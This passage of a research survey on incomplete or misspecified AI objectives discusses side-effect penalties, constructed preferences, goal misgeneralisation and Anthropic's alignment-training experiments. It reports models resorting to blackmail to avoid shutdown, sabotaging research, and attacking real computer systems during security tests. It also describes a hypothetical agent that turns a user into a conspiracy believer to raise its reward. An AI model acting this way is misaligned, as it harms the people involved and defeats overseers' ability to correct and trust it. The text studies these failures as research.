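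Revising the objective also requires the owner to know which attributes matter most at each moment. It is reasonable to expect this of a site owner who left out well-being because it is hard to measure, but much less reasonable to expect it of someone who never thought of well-being and will notice the omission only once the damage is visible.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large number of bits of information about what the designer wants. Answers to 1,000 either-or comparisons, for example, supply at most 1,000 bits. The main condition is that nearly all possible outcomes are close to worthless. An agent that is very good at reaching the highest-scoring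 outcome will probably reach one of these if its objective contains little information about what people want.

An incompetent agent does no such harm. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, which just falls over. They therefore recommend limiting the agent's capability, and they show that the right limit produces outcomes that are valuable as well as safe. Their result does not cover objectives that judge actions directly, such as copying what a human would do. It also assumes that the agent knows its environment and perfectly maximises a single fixed objective, which describes a planner much better than a chatbot.

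### Avoiding side effects that nobody mentioned

Research on side effects aims to make agents safe without a complete objective. In one approach, the agent asks which features of the world it may change. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* describes the main weakness of this approach and of learning from feedback, which is that both depend on how the agent represents the world. For example, an agent pushing a box across a room may dirty a rug. If its description of the room includes the box and the destination but not the rug, it can't ask about the rug or learn to steer around it.

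Another approach is to penalise change in general. As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) recounts, relative reachability penalises actions that make other states harder to reach, so breaking a vase incurs a large penalty because the vase can't be restored. Attainable utility preservation penalises actions that greatly alter how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. In both methods, a fixed number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the task. *Calibrating Conservatism* instead adjusts $\lambda$ as the agent works, which gives a guarantee on how often violations occur.

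These penalties don't need a list of the things the user values, but they also discourage changes that the user wants. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* with a battery-powered toy train. The agent's instructions were only to reach a purple door, but the user also wanted the train kept running. Agents given either of two change penalties treated a new battery as a side effect and let the train stop. In another test, an agent penalized for any departure from the initial state broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is.

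Shah and colleagues proposed to read preferences from the state of the world instead. Suppose Alice has been walking around a room with a fragile vase in the middle, and the vase is still intact when the agent arrives. If she did not care about vases, she would probably have broken it by now. Formally, the agent looks for the reward parameters $\theta$ that make the state it finds, $s_0$, most probable:

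$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

Each $\tau$ is one possible history of what Alice did before the agent arrived. As a made-up example, if the vase would always survive when Alice takes care but only 20% of the time when she doesn't, finding it intact multiplies the odds that she cares by five.

The agent walked around the vase and put the battery in the train. It also harvested apples without being told to, because it found some in a basket near the trees. But unlike both penalty methods, it broke a vase that stood far from any route Alice would have taken, because that vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it.

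This method also relied on hand-coded features, including the number of broken vases, and on a known model of how the world works. The designer can leave the vase out of the objective but still has to think of it when describing the world. Relative reachability needs the model but not the list of features. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that impact measures are usable only in fairly simple settings such as gridworlds, because they require observable states, while advanced agents can work in environments that nobody can fully observe.

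*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty on language-model agents that could do each other favours. Some favours were traps that could harm an absent team. The penalty cut the share of trap favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also cut the share of all favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. The researchers had already identified the harm they wanted to prevent, so the experiment provides little evidence about harms that nobody has thought of.

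### Agents that know what people usually want

If common sense makes a decorator's contract work, an agent with enough of it could also manage with an incomplete objective. In an early version of this reply, LaCroix and Bengio argued that people's intuitive knowledge of acceptable behaviour doesn't fit into a short list of rules, and that deep neural networks can represent it better. In many such networks, the function from inputs to outputs consists of linear pieces, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers, so an equivalent list of rules would be impractically long. Language models have since learned from an enormous amount of human writing, most of it by people who take ordinary preferences for granted, such as wanting to keep carpets clean.

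Krentsel and colleagues accept that agents have broad knowledge but doubt that they apply it reliably. The agent delivered a key-value store that stored nothing, which a human expert would probably have rejected however fast it was.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 language models on 205 simulated requests with unstated requirements, mostly based on what people do with their phones. One request was to delete old documents to free up space, where a sensible helper would leave active projects alone and check for backups. The best model met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. But the study kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so ordinary requests are surely easier. The leading models tested also date from 2025.

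Agents also seem to handle some omissions much better than others. *AM-Bench* (2026) removed or blurred different parts of a task. Doing this to the goal lowered completion by 57.2 percentage points, partly because many agents stopped to ask for what was missing. Doing it to a constraint lowered completion by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraint fell by 73.0. A missing constraint doesn't hold up the work as a missing goal does, so nothing prompts the agent to ask. Part of the drop in compliance may not reflect poor judgement, since a human couldn't obey an arbitrary rule without hearing of it either.

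Agents do little better when their whole task is to look for gaps. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), they reviewed software specifications for four kinds of flaw. They did worst on omissions, meeting only 22.8% of the criteria, and better on ambiguities and contradictions. Even when they correctly identified a flaw, their revisions met only 47% of the criteria for fixing it.

All these tests need an answer key. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) distinguishes a project's true requirements, the ones the user has stated and the ones the agent infers. An agent that infers nothing beyond the stated requirements is executing the instruction literally. An agent is "outcome aligned" if it meets all the true requirements while the user has still stated only some of them. The researchers fix the true requirements before each episode begins because they need them to score it. High scores would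 therefore show that agents can recover requirements that somebody foresaw and wrote down, which would include those in the carpet example and probably the river example.

No answer key can cover a case that nobody foresaw. For such cases, Krentsel and colleagues recommend releasing software to a few users first, watching what happens and revising the requirements, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's site owner keeps revising the objective. They don't expect extra AI reviewers to help much if they all work from the same incomplete specification. They also observe that people often discover what they want only by using the software. The company may have had no view on four-figure refunds until it issued one.

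## The view that there may be no settled goal to match

Some researchers doubt the assumption, made in most explanations of misspecified objectives, that the user wants something definite and that an error arises between the user's mind and the agent's behaviour. They argue that people often work out what they want only when someone asks. If a company has no view on large refunds until it issues one, for example, its specification cannot have left that view out. They also argue that agents can change what people want, and that preferences may be the wrong target anyway.

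### Two answers from the same gambler

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male students about pairs of imaginary bets with similar average winnings. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, an average win of $3.95. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, an average win of $3.94.

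The students first said which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each. Someone who would rather play the safe bet should ask at least as much for it as for the long shot.

The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 did so every time they had chosen the safe bet. Indifference does not explain this, because students who contradicted themselves had rated their original preference just as strong as students who didn't. Carelessness does not explain it either. It should have produced as many errors in the other direction, but 144 students never chose the long shot and then put a higher price on the safe bet.

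Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that this happens because people answer the two questions in different ways. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little, so they overprice long shots. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and focus more on the odds.

The effect persisted when real money was at stake. Fourteen other students gave every answer three times and then played the bets on a roulette wheel. Six of them reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five reversed sometimes. In an interview transcript shared by Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student chose a near-certain 400 points over a 31% chance of 1,600 three times in a row, but finally priced the first bet at 400 points and the second at 550. A trader who owned both bets could sell this student the long shot for 550, swap it for the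 safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for 400. The trader would then own both bets again, and the student would have lost 150 points.

The experimenters pointed out the inconsistency to the eleven students who had reversed. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three changed one only after hearing how a trader could exploit them. The other two refused and insisted that their original answers reflected their true feelings.

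An agent that learned from these students' choices would conclude that they preferred safe bets, while one that learned from their prices would conclude the opposite. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, argues that people often construct a preference while answering, and asks in what sense preferences exist if the method of asking can change their order.

The experiment supports a fairly narrow version of this claim. Lichtenstein and Slovic designed the bets in each pair to be almost equally good, and every student presumably preferred winning money to losing it. The interviews are also ambiguous, because the nine who changed their answers may have discovered what they wanted all along or made up their minds under pressure from the experimenter.

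### Whose preferences count when they change

Even someone with clear preferences today may have different ones next year. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add this possibility to the Markov decision process. Their model includes the person's state of mind, $\theta$, which covers anything that affects how the person judges the agent's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the agent's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the outside world. Write $R_\theta(t)$ for the reward that state of mind $\theta$ gives to step $t$, counting from 0. Over $H$ steps, an agent could maximise

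$$R_{\theta_0}(0) + R_{\theta_1}(1) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(H-1)$$

which judges each step by the person's preferences at the time. Using $\theta_0$ in every term judges every step by the person's initial preferences, and using $\theta_H$ in every term judges every step by their final ones.

These can lead to three different plans. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that at the start of each of three years an assistant either encourages him or leaves him alone. When encouraged, he spends the year writing poetry and comes to loathe it; otherwise he does something else and his ambition returns. The ambitious Derek values a year of poetry at 10, the disillusioned Derek values it at −10, and both value any other year at 0.

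| Plan | Judged by his initial preferences | Judged by his preferences during each year | Judged by his final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry for three years | 30 | −30 | −30 |
| Poetry for two years, then a year off | 20 | −20 | 20 |
| No poetry | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Derek should write poetry for all three years according to his initial preferences, but never start according to his preferences at the time. His final preferences favor writing for two years and then stopping, so that his ambition returns and he looks back fondly on those two years, even though he hated them. Carroll and colleagues' own version of the case has the same three solutions.

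An agent can also earn more reward by changing the person. In another of their cases, an agent can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially assigns a reward of −100 to seeing them and 10 to being left alone. Seeing them makes him a believer, who assigns 100 to seeing more and −100 to being left alone. If the agent scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step, leaving him alone for three steps earns 30, while showing him conspiracy theories for three steps earns $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$. The agent therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Scoring every step by his initial preferences would prevent this, but if Bob had been a believer at the start, the agent would keep him one.

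Carroll and colleagues then apply the same numbers to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she is energised she is glad of the nudges. Many people would want the agent to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. No formula that uses only the rewards and the effects of actions can produce both results, because these are identical in the two cases.

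The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds that each either encourages influence that people may not want or makes the agent too cautious. The most cautious objective allows only plans that every version of the person likes at least as much as inaction. It protects Bob, but it also stops the trainer from nudging Diana. Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems already reflect an unacknowledged choice among these objectives. Recommender systems that maximise clicks roughly follow users' preferences at the time. Chatbot training comes closer to following final preferences, since people rate an answer after reading it, when any flattery has already influenced them.

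These toy cases use invented rewards, so they show that an objective can fail, but not how often it does. Adding up Bob's rewards also assumes that 100 points mean the same to him before and after his conversion, which many philosophers would dispute. But the cases do show that the difficulty lies in deciding how to weigh a person's different selves, not in writing that decision as a reward function. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has made the decision, a single reward function can express it, as long as the function can depend on the whole history. Even complete knowledge of Derek's preferences at every moment of his life would not settle how to weigh them.

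### Standards for a role instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) conclude that agents should not target preferences at all. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach, in which a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number) represents what a person wants, and an aligned agent maximises that number.

One of their objections is that some options may have no ranking. A person might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a rich country without political freedom. They may prefer neither without regarding them as equal. If the options were equal, a slightly higher salary abroad would decide it, but for many people it wouldn't. A utility function cannot represent this because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

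They also object that a bare ranking of preferences leaves out the reasons behind them. For example, an agent cannot predict what someone will want next time from the fact alone that they took the train instead of a plane. The prediction depends on whether they were saving money, cutting emissions or afraid of flying.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an agent should instead meet standards suited to its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good general-purpose assistant should stay aware that it may not know what the user wants, help with a hard choice without pretending to know the best answer, let the user's values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others. The people a system affects should negotiate its standards.

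They argue that developers already work this way to some extent, whatever they call it. The people who rate chatbot answers during training usually judge how well an answer follows instructions or whether it is harmful, rather than what they would personally like. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this argument and adds that the training data is fixed, so a deployed model keeps following old judgements while its users and the world change.

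Under this proposal, an assistant can respond sensibly to Derek by explaining what a poet's life is like and letting him decide. But somebody still has to specify what a good assistant does, and that specification will have gaps, just as contracts do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that their list is only a set of suggestions. The assistant also still has to find out what each user wants from each request, because a standard of good assistance doesn't cover details such as which account the rent should come from.

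### Feedback from people who disagree

A developer who trains one agent for many people faces a further difficulty, even if each person knows exactly what they want. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study feedback that depends on hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the data the reward model receives, such as who gave the feedback.

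They proved that the standard method of learning from comparisons then ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, provided every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared. An answer's score is, in effect, its average win rate against the other answers.

Suppose a chatbot can reply to a user with a short answer, a long answer or a question. Most of its users (55%) rank the short answer first, the long answer second and the question third. The other 45% rank the long answer first, the question second and the short answer third.

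| Reply | Share of comparisons won | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 55% against long, 55% against question | 55% |
| Long answer | 45% against short, 100% against question | 72.5% |
| Question | 45% against short, 0% against long | 22.5% |

The reward model learns to rank the long answer first, the short one second and the question last. No user has that ranking, and 55% of users prefer the short answer to the long one. If the developer removed the question from the data, the model would rank the short answer first. So the learned ranking of two answers can depend on which other responses the developer included.

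Comparisons also don't record how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users are from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose these high-income students make up 80% of users and each lose 1 point of value from reading about the grant, while each low-income student gains 20. Mentioning the grant is worth $0.2(20) - 0.8(1) = 3.2$ points per user on average, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to do that. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data.

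They also tested real chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, and a wider range indicates that hidden context matters more. In one version, the content of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the pooled data.

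Pooling made the reward model more likely to prefer harmful answers. The researchers tested whether each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. A standard model trained on harmlessness alone did so for 3.7% of the prompts, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The model trained on the pooled data preferred the harmful answer for 25.1%. Using a score near the bottom of the range predicted for each answer cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

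These results are a serious problem for training one agent on many people's feedback, but they don't show that individuals lack settled goals. Every user in the made-up example has a complete and stable ranking. Including who gave each answer in the reward model's input would solve that problem, but it wouldn't help Derek.

### Tasks with a clear enough goal

For many everyday requests, the doubts about settled goals hardly matter. The user in the rent story wants the landlord to have the money and doesn't want to go overdrawn. She would say so whether asked to choose between outcomes or to put a price on them, and she would almost certainly say the same next month. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that in fairly narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people are usually willing to trade one value off against another, so a reward function can be appropriate. In Carroll and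 colleagues' model, changing preferences cause no difficulty if one policy is best under all of them.

A user can also have a goal without having a complete utility function. Mechergui and Sreedharan's expectation set, for example, only lists conditions on what the agent should visit or avoid. A user may not know how to rank her credit card against her savings and still be sure that the account must not go below zero.

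But such conditions can also change. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Both instructions are clear, but a list of conditions doesn't settle whether the assistant should obey the earlier Alice or the later one.

### Misspecification when the goal is still forming

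The usual definition of misspecification is a mismatch between an objective and the user's true goal, so it doesn't seem to apply when the user hasn't decided what she wants. If the user in the rent story hasn't yet chosen between using her card, using her savings and offering the landlord half, charging the card at once doesn't go against any choice she has made.

Her instruction can still be misspecified with respect to any goals she has settled. If she already wants to avoid an overdraft, and the assistant could satisfy "pay my rent" by emptying her account, the usual definition of misspecification applies.

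One could also judge the instruction by the goal she would have reached with more time to think. If ten minutes' thought would have led her to offer the landlord half, an instruction that let the assistant pay in full was misspecified. But the assistant may influence that thinking. If it can persuade her to approve of whatever it has done, every objective will look correct afterwards, just as Bob the believer approves of the conspiracy theories. The test therefore has to exclude goals that the assistant talked her into, and Carroll and colleagues found no general way to separate acceptable from unacceptable influence.

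An assistant held to the standards of its role does not have to predict her eventual goal. A good assistant would notice that she had several ways to pay and set them out before spending anything. By that standard, the mistake was to treat an opening request as a finished instruction. Jo and colleagues object to the same thing in systems that execute requests immediately. She could not have prevented the mistake by wording her request better, because she did not yet know what to ask for.

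## The view that specification is no longer the main obstacle

Critics of research on misspecified objectives make two arguments. The first is that language models now grasp what people mean, so a user's exact wording matters less and literal-minded agents are no longer a worry. The second is that an agent can learn a different objective even when its developer gives it a correct one, and may then pursue that objective however well a user words her request.

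### What GPT-4's common sense was supposed to show

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023) argues that specification has turned out easier than some well-known pessimists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expected. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had illustrated the problem with a parable in which someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and the wish-granting device throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares used the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods. He called the story "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

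According to Barnett, MIRI predicted that it would be hard to specify an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and that it would also be hard to get an AI to care about maximising that function. Barnett thinks that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, is strong evidence against the first prediction but leaves the second open. GPT-4 generally did what people intended, even when their literal words differed, and it gave reasonable answers when asked whether an outcome was good or bad.

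Barnett does not claim that MIRI predicted advanced AI would fail to understand people. An AI that merely understood human values could lie about them or keep quiet. A usable function, by contrast, scores any outcome, so a programmer could in principle connect it to a machine that maximises the score.

Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He wrote that the hard part was always getting the right thing into the AI's preferences. The parable of the wish was one step in that argument. Because human wishes are complicated, developers have to get a great deal of detail into those preferences, using methods that would be unreliable even for a single yes-or-no fact.

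This reply denies something Barnett had not said, and the documents he quotes largely support his reading. In 2016, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". MIRI's 2017 technical agenda called it implausible, if not impossible, to write out an operator's full intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks. But the same agenda also makes Yudkowsky's point that an AI could work out its makers' intentions without adopting them, just as people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway.

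The order in which an AI acquires its goals and its understanding matters more here than who predicted what. In MIRI's older picture, programmers write the goal first, and the AI comes to understand people later, while already pursuing that goal. In an essay, MIRI's Rob Bensinger described such an AI as a genie that "knows but doesn't care". Barnett reads the essay as describing an AI that pursues the objective its programmers wrote, with no regard for what they meant by it. The programmers cannot fix this by telling the AI to adopt better values once it is clever enough, because they have to write that instruction in code too, before the AI can interpret it.

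Language models learn human concepts from text before anyone trains them to act, so a developer can refer to those concepts in plain English. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that neither of them had expected AI to handle language so well so early.

The commenters on Barnett's post disagreed about how much this helps. One summarised Barnett's position as a very short specification, code that queries GPT about what is good, and he accepted the summary as reasonably accurate. A sceptic answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short and does nothing to solve alignment. Others objected that a stranger on the phone is slower than the machine and lacks context, whereas a language model can be part of the agent's own reasoning. They were right about that difference, but the sceptic's point still holds, because good answers give no protection unless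 the agent asks for them and acts on them.

Barnett's standard has a further gap for ordinary users. A function that judges as well as an average person would reject both tea without water and a flooded room. But an average person would not know that the user in the rent story has a card close to its limit, or that she thinks the assistant can see when her rent is due, and a model with flawless common sense could lack both facts too. The function can also judge only what somebody describes to it, so an immediate rent payment looks fine if nobody foresees that an electricity bill will go out tomorrow. Language models also still miss many requirements that a sensible person would fill in.

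### The right reward and the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralisation in 2022, using CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the agent for getting the coin, which was what they wanted it to do. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it after training, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had kept its abilities and used them for the wrong goal. The reward function was still correct in the new levels, so changing it would not have helped.

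In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out which training objectives allow goal misgeneralization. In their main example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. The true goal $R$ is to reach the cheese, but a proxy goal of reaching the corner requires the same behaviour in most mazes.

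Write $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in maze $\theta$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy for that maze:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

A maze is distinguishing if some policy that is perfect for the proxy goal has a regret of more than $C$ under the true goal. Such mazes make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment. In every other maze, any policy that is perfect for the proxy goal is also perfect for the true goal, so training there cannot distinguish the two goals.

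Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward over a fixed mix of mazes. Training is never perfect, so suppose it can end with any policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and earns a reward there more than $\beta C$ below the best achievable.

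In a made-up example, the mouse gets a reward of 1 for finding the cheese and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The cheese is in the corner in 999 of 1,000 training mazes. A mouse that always heads for the corner and stays there averages 0.999, so training that accepts any average reward within 0.01 of the best can produce this mouse. If the cheese is never in the corner or on the way to it in deployment, the mouse gets no reward.

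The alternative is to minimise the agent's worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent gets. An adversary chooses the mazes where this gap is largest. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing those mazes until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum also gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable reward in deployment, whatever the mix of mazes. The proof assumes the agent can see which maze it is in, so that a single policy can be optimal in every maze.

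The result about average reward shows only that misgeneralisation is possible. The analysis leaves out a neural network's inductive biases, on which its choice among the acceptable policies depends. So Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents in three kinds of gridworld, varying the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Standard training produced agents that pursued the proxy. Existing regret-based methods were more robust but also sometimes failed.

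The designer still has to specify the goal correctly. The guarantee assumes that the agent can train in the unusual mazes and that the reward is right in them, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such corner cases. Alice, the designer in *Inverse Reward Design*, never considered lava. An adversary could put lava in her training maps, but the agent would still learn from a reward function that ignores it.

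CoinRun can even be seen as a case of an incomplete objective. The designers gave the agent a reward and a set of levels, but the two together did not determine whether the goal was to reach the coin or the end of the level. A human player would have guessed the coin, because people know what coins are for in games. Language models have this information too, so there is some hope that they would also learn the intended goal from ambiguous training.

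### Teaching Claude to refuse and teaching it why

Experiments at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, give this hope only partial support. In 2025, its researchers put models in fictional ethical dilemmas and found that some would resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used such dilemmas to measure how far alignment training carries over to new situations. Each test gives the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The main score is the average rate of misconduct over three tests, in which the model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

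They gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of additional training. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Additional training | Size in tokens | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that include ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples of that kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
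| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

In all of the about 10,000 training examples behind the 15% figure, the assistant resisted a temptation very similar to those in the tests, yet training on them barely helped. To get examples with better reasoning, the researchers instructed the model to think carefully about rules, honesty and its own uncertainty. They deleted these instructions before training so that the model would learn to reason this way without them.

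The advice in the last row looked quite unlike the tests, because the user had the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it, not act. For each conversation, Claude rewrote a draft answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

In a broader automated audit, training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misconduct, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. It was trained on artificial dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

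In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not focus on blackmail. In a small model, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude's safety training left a gap because nearly all of it consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. They think that when Claude faced a dramatic scenario and could act, it fell back on what it had absorbed from ordinary text, including science fiction about AIs that behave badly. Consistent with this, the model behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They do not conclude that Claude had learned a wrong goal, although a model that behaves well only in near copies of its training examples does resemble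 the mouse that learned to go to the corner.

Flawed specification also played a part. The researchers tried using the preference model, which scores answers during Claude's training, to choose training examples, but this worked even worse than plain examples of good conduct. They believe the preference model's scores were an unreliable guide to good behaviour in these dilemmas. The training that carried over best gave the model being trained more information about what Anthropic wanted and why, so to that extent Anthropic improved generalisation by specifying its objective better.

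The blackmail transcripts also count against the idea that common sense stops agents from being literal-minded. In one of them, the model had the primary goal of serving American interests and learned that an executive called Kyle was about to shut it down. It wrote in its reasoning that using Kyle's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", but it gave priority to its written goal and acted on it, as Bensinger's genie would have done.

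These experiments tested mostly small and mid-sized models in a limited set of scenarios, and Anthropic researchers differ in their assessments of alignment. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), an Anthropic researcher called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones. Lindsey (2026) is less positive about current models in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in a narrow range of situations.

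### Wanting to help and knowing how

Even if an agent's willingness to help generalised perfectly, the agent could still fail. An agent is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants, a definition of alignment that the researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018. An agent can meet this definition and still be wrong about what the user wants. The definition is appealing because such an agent has a reason to correct its own mistakes.

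People who study user error reply that an agent with the goal of helping still needs to find out what would help. The agents in their own models already have this goal. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the agent gains only when the human does, but it still makes 90 paperclips for someone who would have been better off with 50 of each item. Mechergui and Sreedharan's kitchen agent aims only to satisfy users, but it needs an algorithm to find out what would satisfy them.

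Some invented numbers for the rent story show how little good intentions guarantee. If the user has enough in her current account, paying at once is worth 10 to her and paying later by card is worth 6. If she doesn't, paying at once is worth −30 and the card payment 10. An assistant that thinks there is a 20% chance she is short of money expects

$$0.8(10) + 0.2(-30) = 2$$

from paying at once and

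$$0.8(6) + 0.2(10) = 6.8$$

from using the card. If it asks her first, it can choose the better option either way and get 10, so asking is worthwhile unless the interruption costs her more than 3.2.

Now suppose the assistant is 99.9% sure she has enough. Paying at once is worth 9.96 on average and asking would add only 0.04, so the assistant will pay without asking if interrupting her has even a slight downside. If she is short, it overdraws her account. The assistant is trying equally hard to help in both cases, but in one it is wrongly confident that she has enough.

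It should be possible to tell this kind of failure from the kind in the blackmail tests by determining what the agent expected the user to think. An agent that sincerely expects approval has misunderstood something, whereas one that foresees the user's objection and goes ahead anyway does not lack information, and a clearer request might not stop it. But it is hard to find out what an agent expected. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which is one reason the team wants to monitor models' internal activations directly.

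Common sense covers omissions that any stranger could fill, such as the water in the tea. Poor generalisation explains agents that understand an objection and override it, as well as agents like the one in CoinRun that learned the wrong goal. Neither explains the case of the tourist who has never heard of the metro, or of the user whose instruction would have been complete for the assistant she imagined. An agent that understands people well in general and is truly trying to help these two could still fail them.

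Yudkowsky could accept all this and still call it a minor problem, because his concern is whether a superintelligence would leave humanity alive. That requires an AI to reliably keep a goal that is cruder than what users want. An agent paying someone's rent has to get far more detail right, though much less is at stake. Specification could therefore cause much of what goes wrong for users even if it is a small part of the danger from superintelligence.

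The causes can also combine. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Attacking the targets would have been harmless in the closed environment the testers thought they had set up, much as the instruction from the user with the two switches was safe only in the world she imagined. But in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company also blamed the models for motivated reasoning and for "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". Correcting the testers' mistake about the network would have kept the models off real systems but not removed that willingness.

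## Can a system separate what users want from what they wrongly believe?

Mechergui and Sreedharan's methods start with an exact copy of the user's beliefs. Outside a simulation, an agent would have to infer those beliefs, mostly from what the user does. But people act on both their wants and their beliefs, so the agent would have to work out two unknowns from one set of observations.

### Why did Alice call?

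Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, illustrate the problem with a poker game. Alice is playing against Bob and must call or fold. She has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two missing tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice may want the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to seduce him by letting him win.

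Suppose that, compared with folding, calling wins Alice $100 if her hand is better and loses her $100 if it is worse. If she thinks her hand is better with probability $p$, calling changes her expected winnings by $100p - 100(1-p) = 200p - 100$ dollars.

| What Alice wants | She trusts the odds ($p = 0.9$) | She trusts Bob's confidence ($p = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
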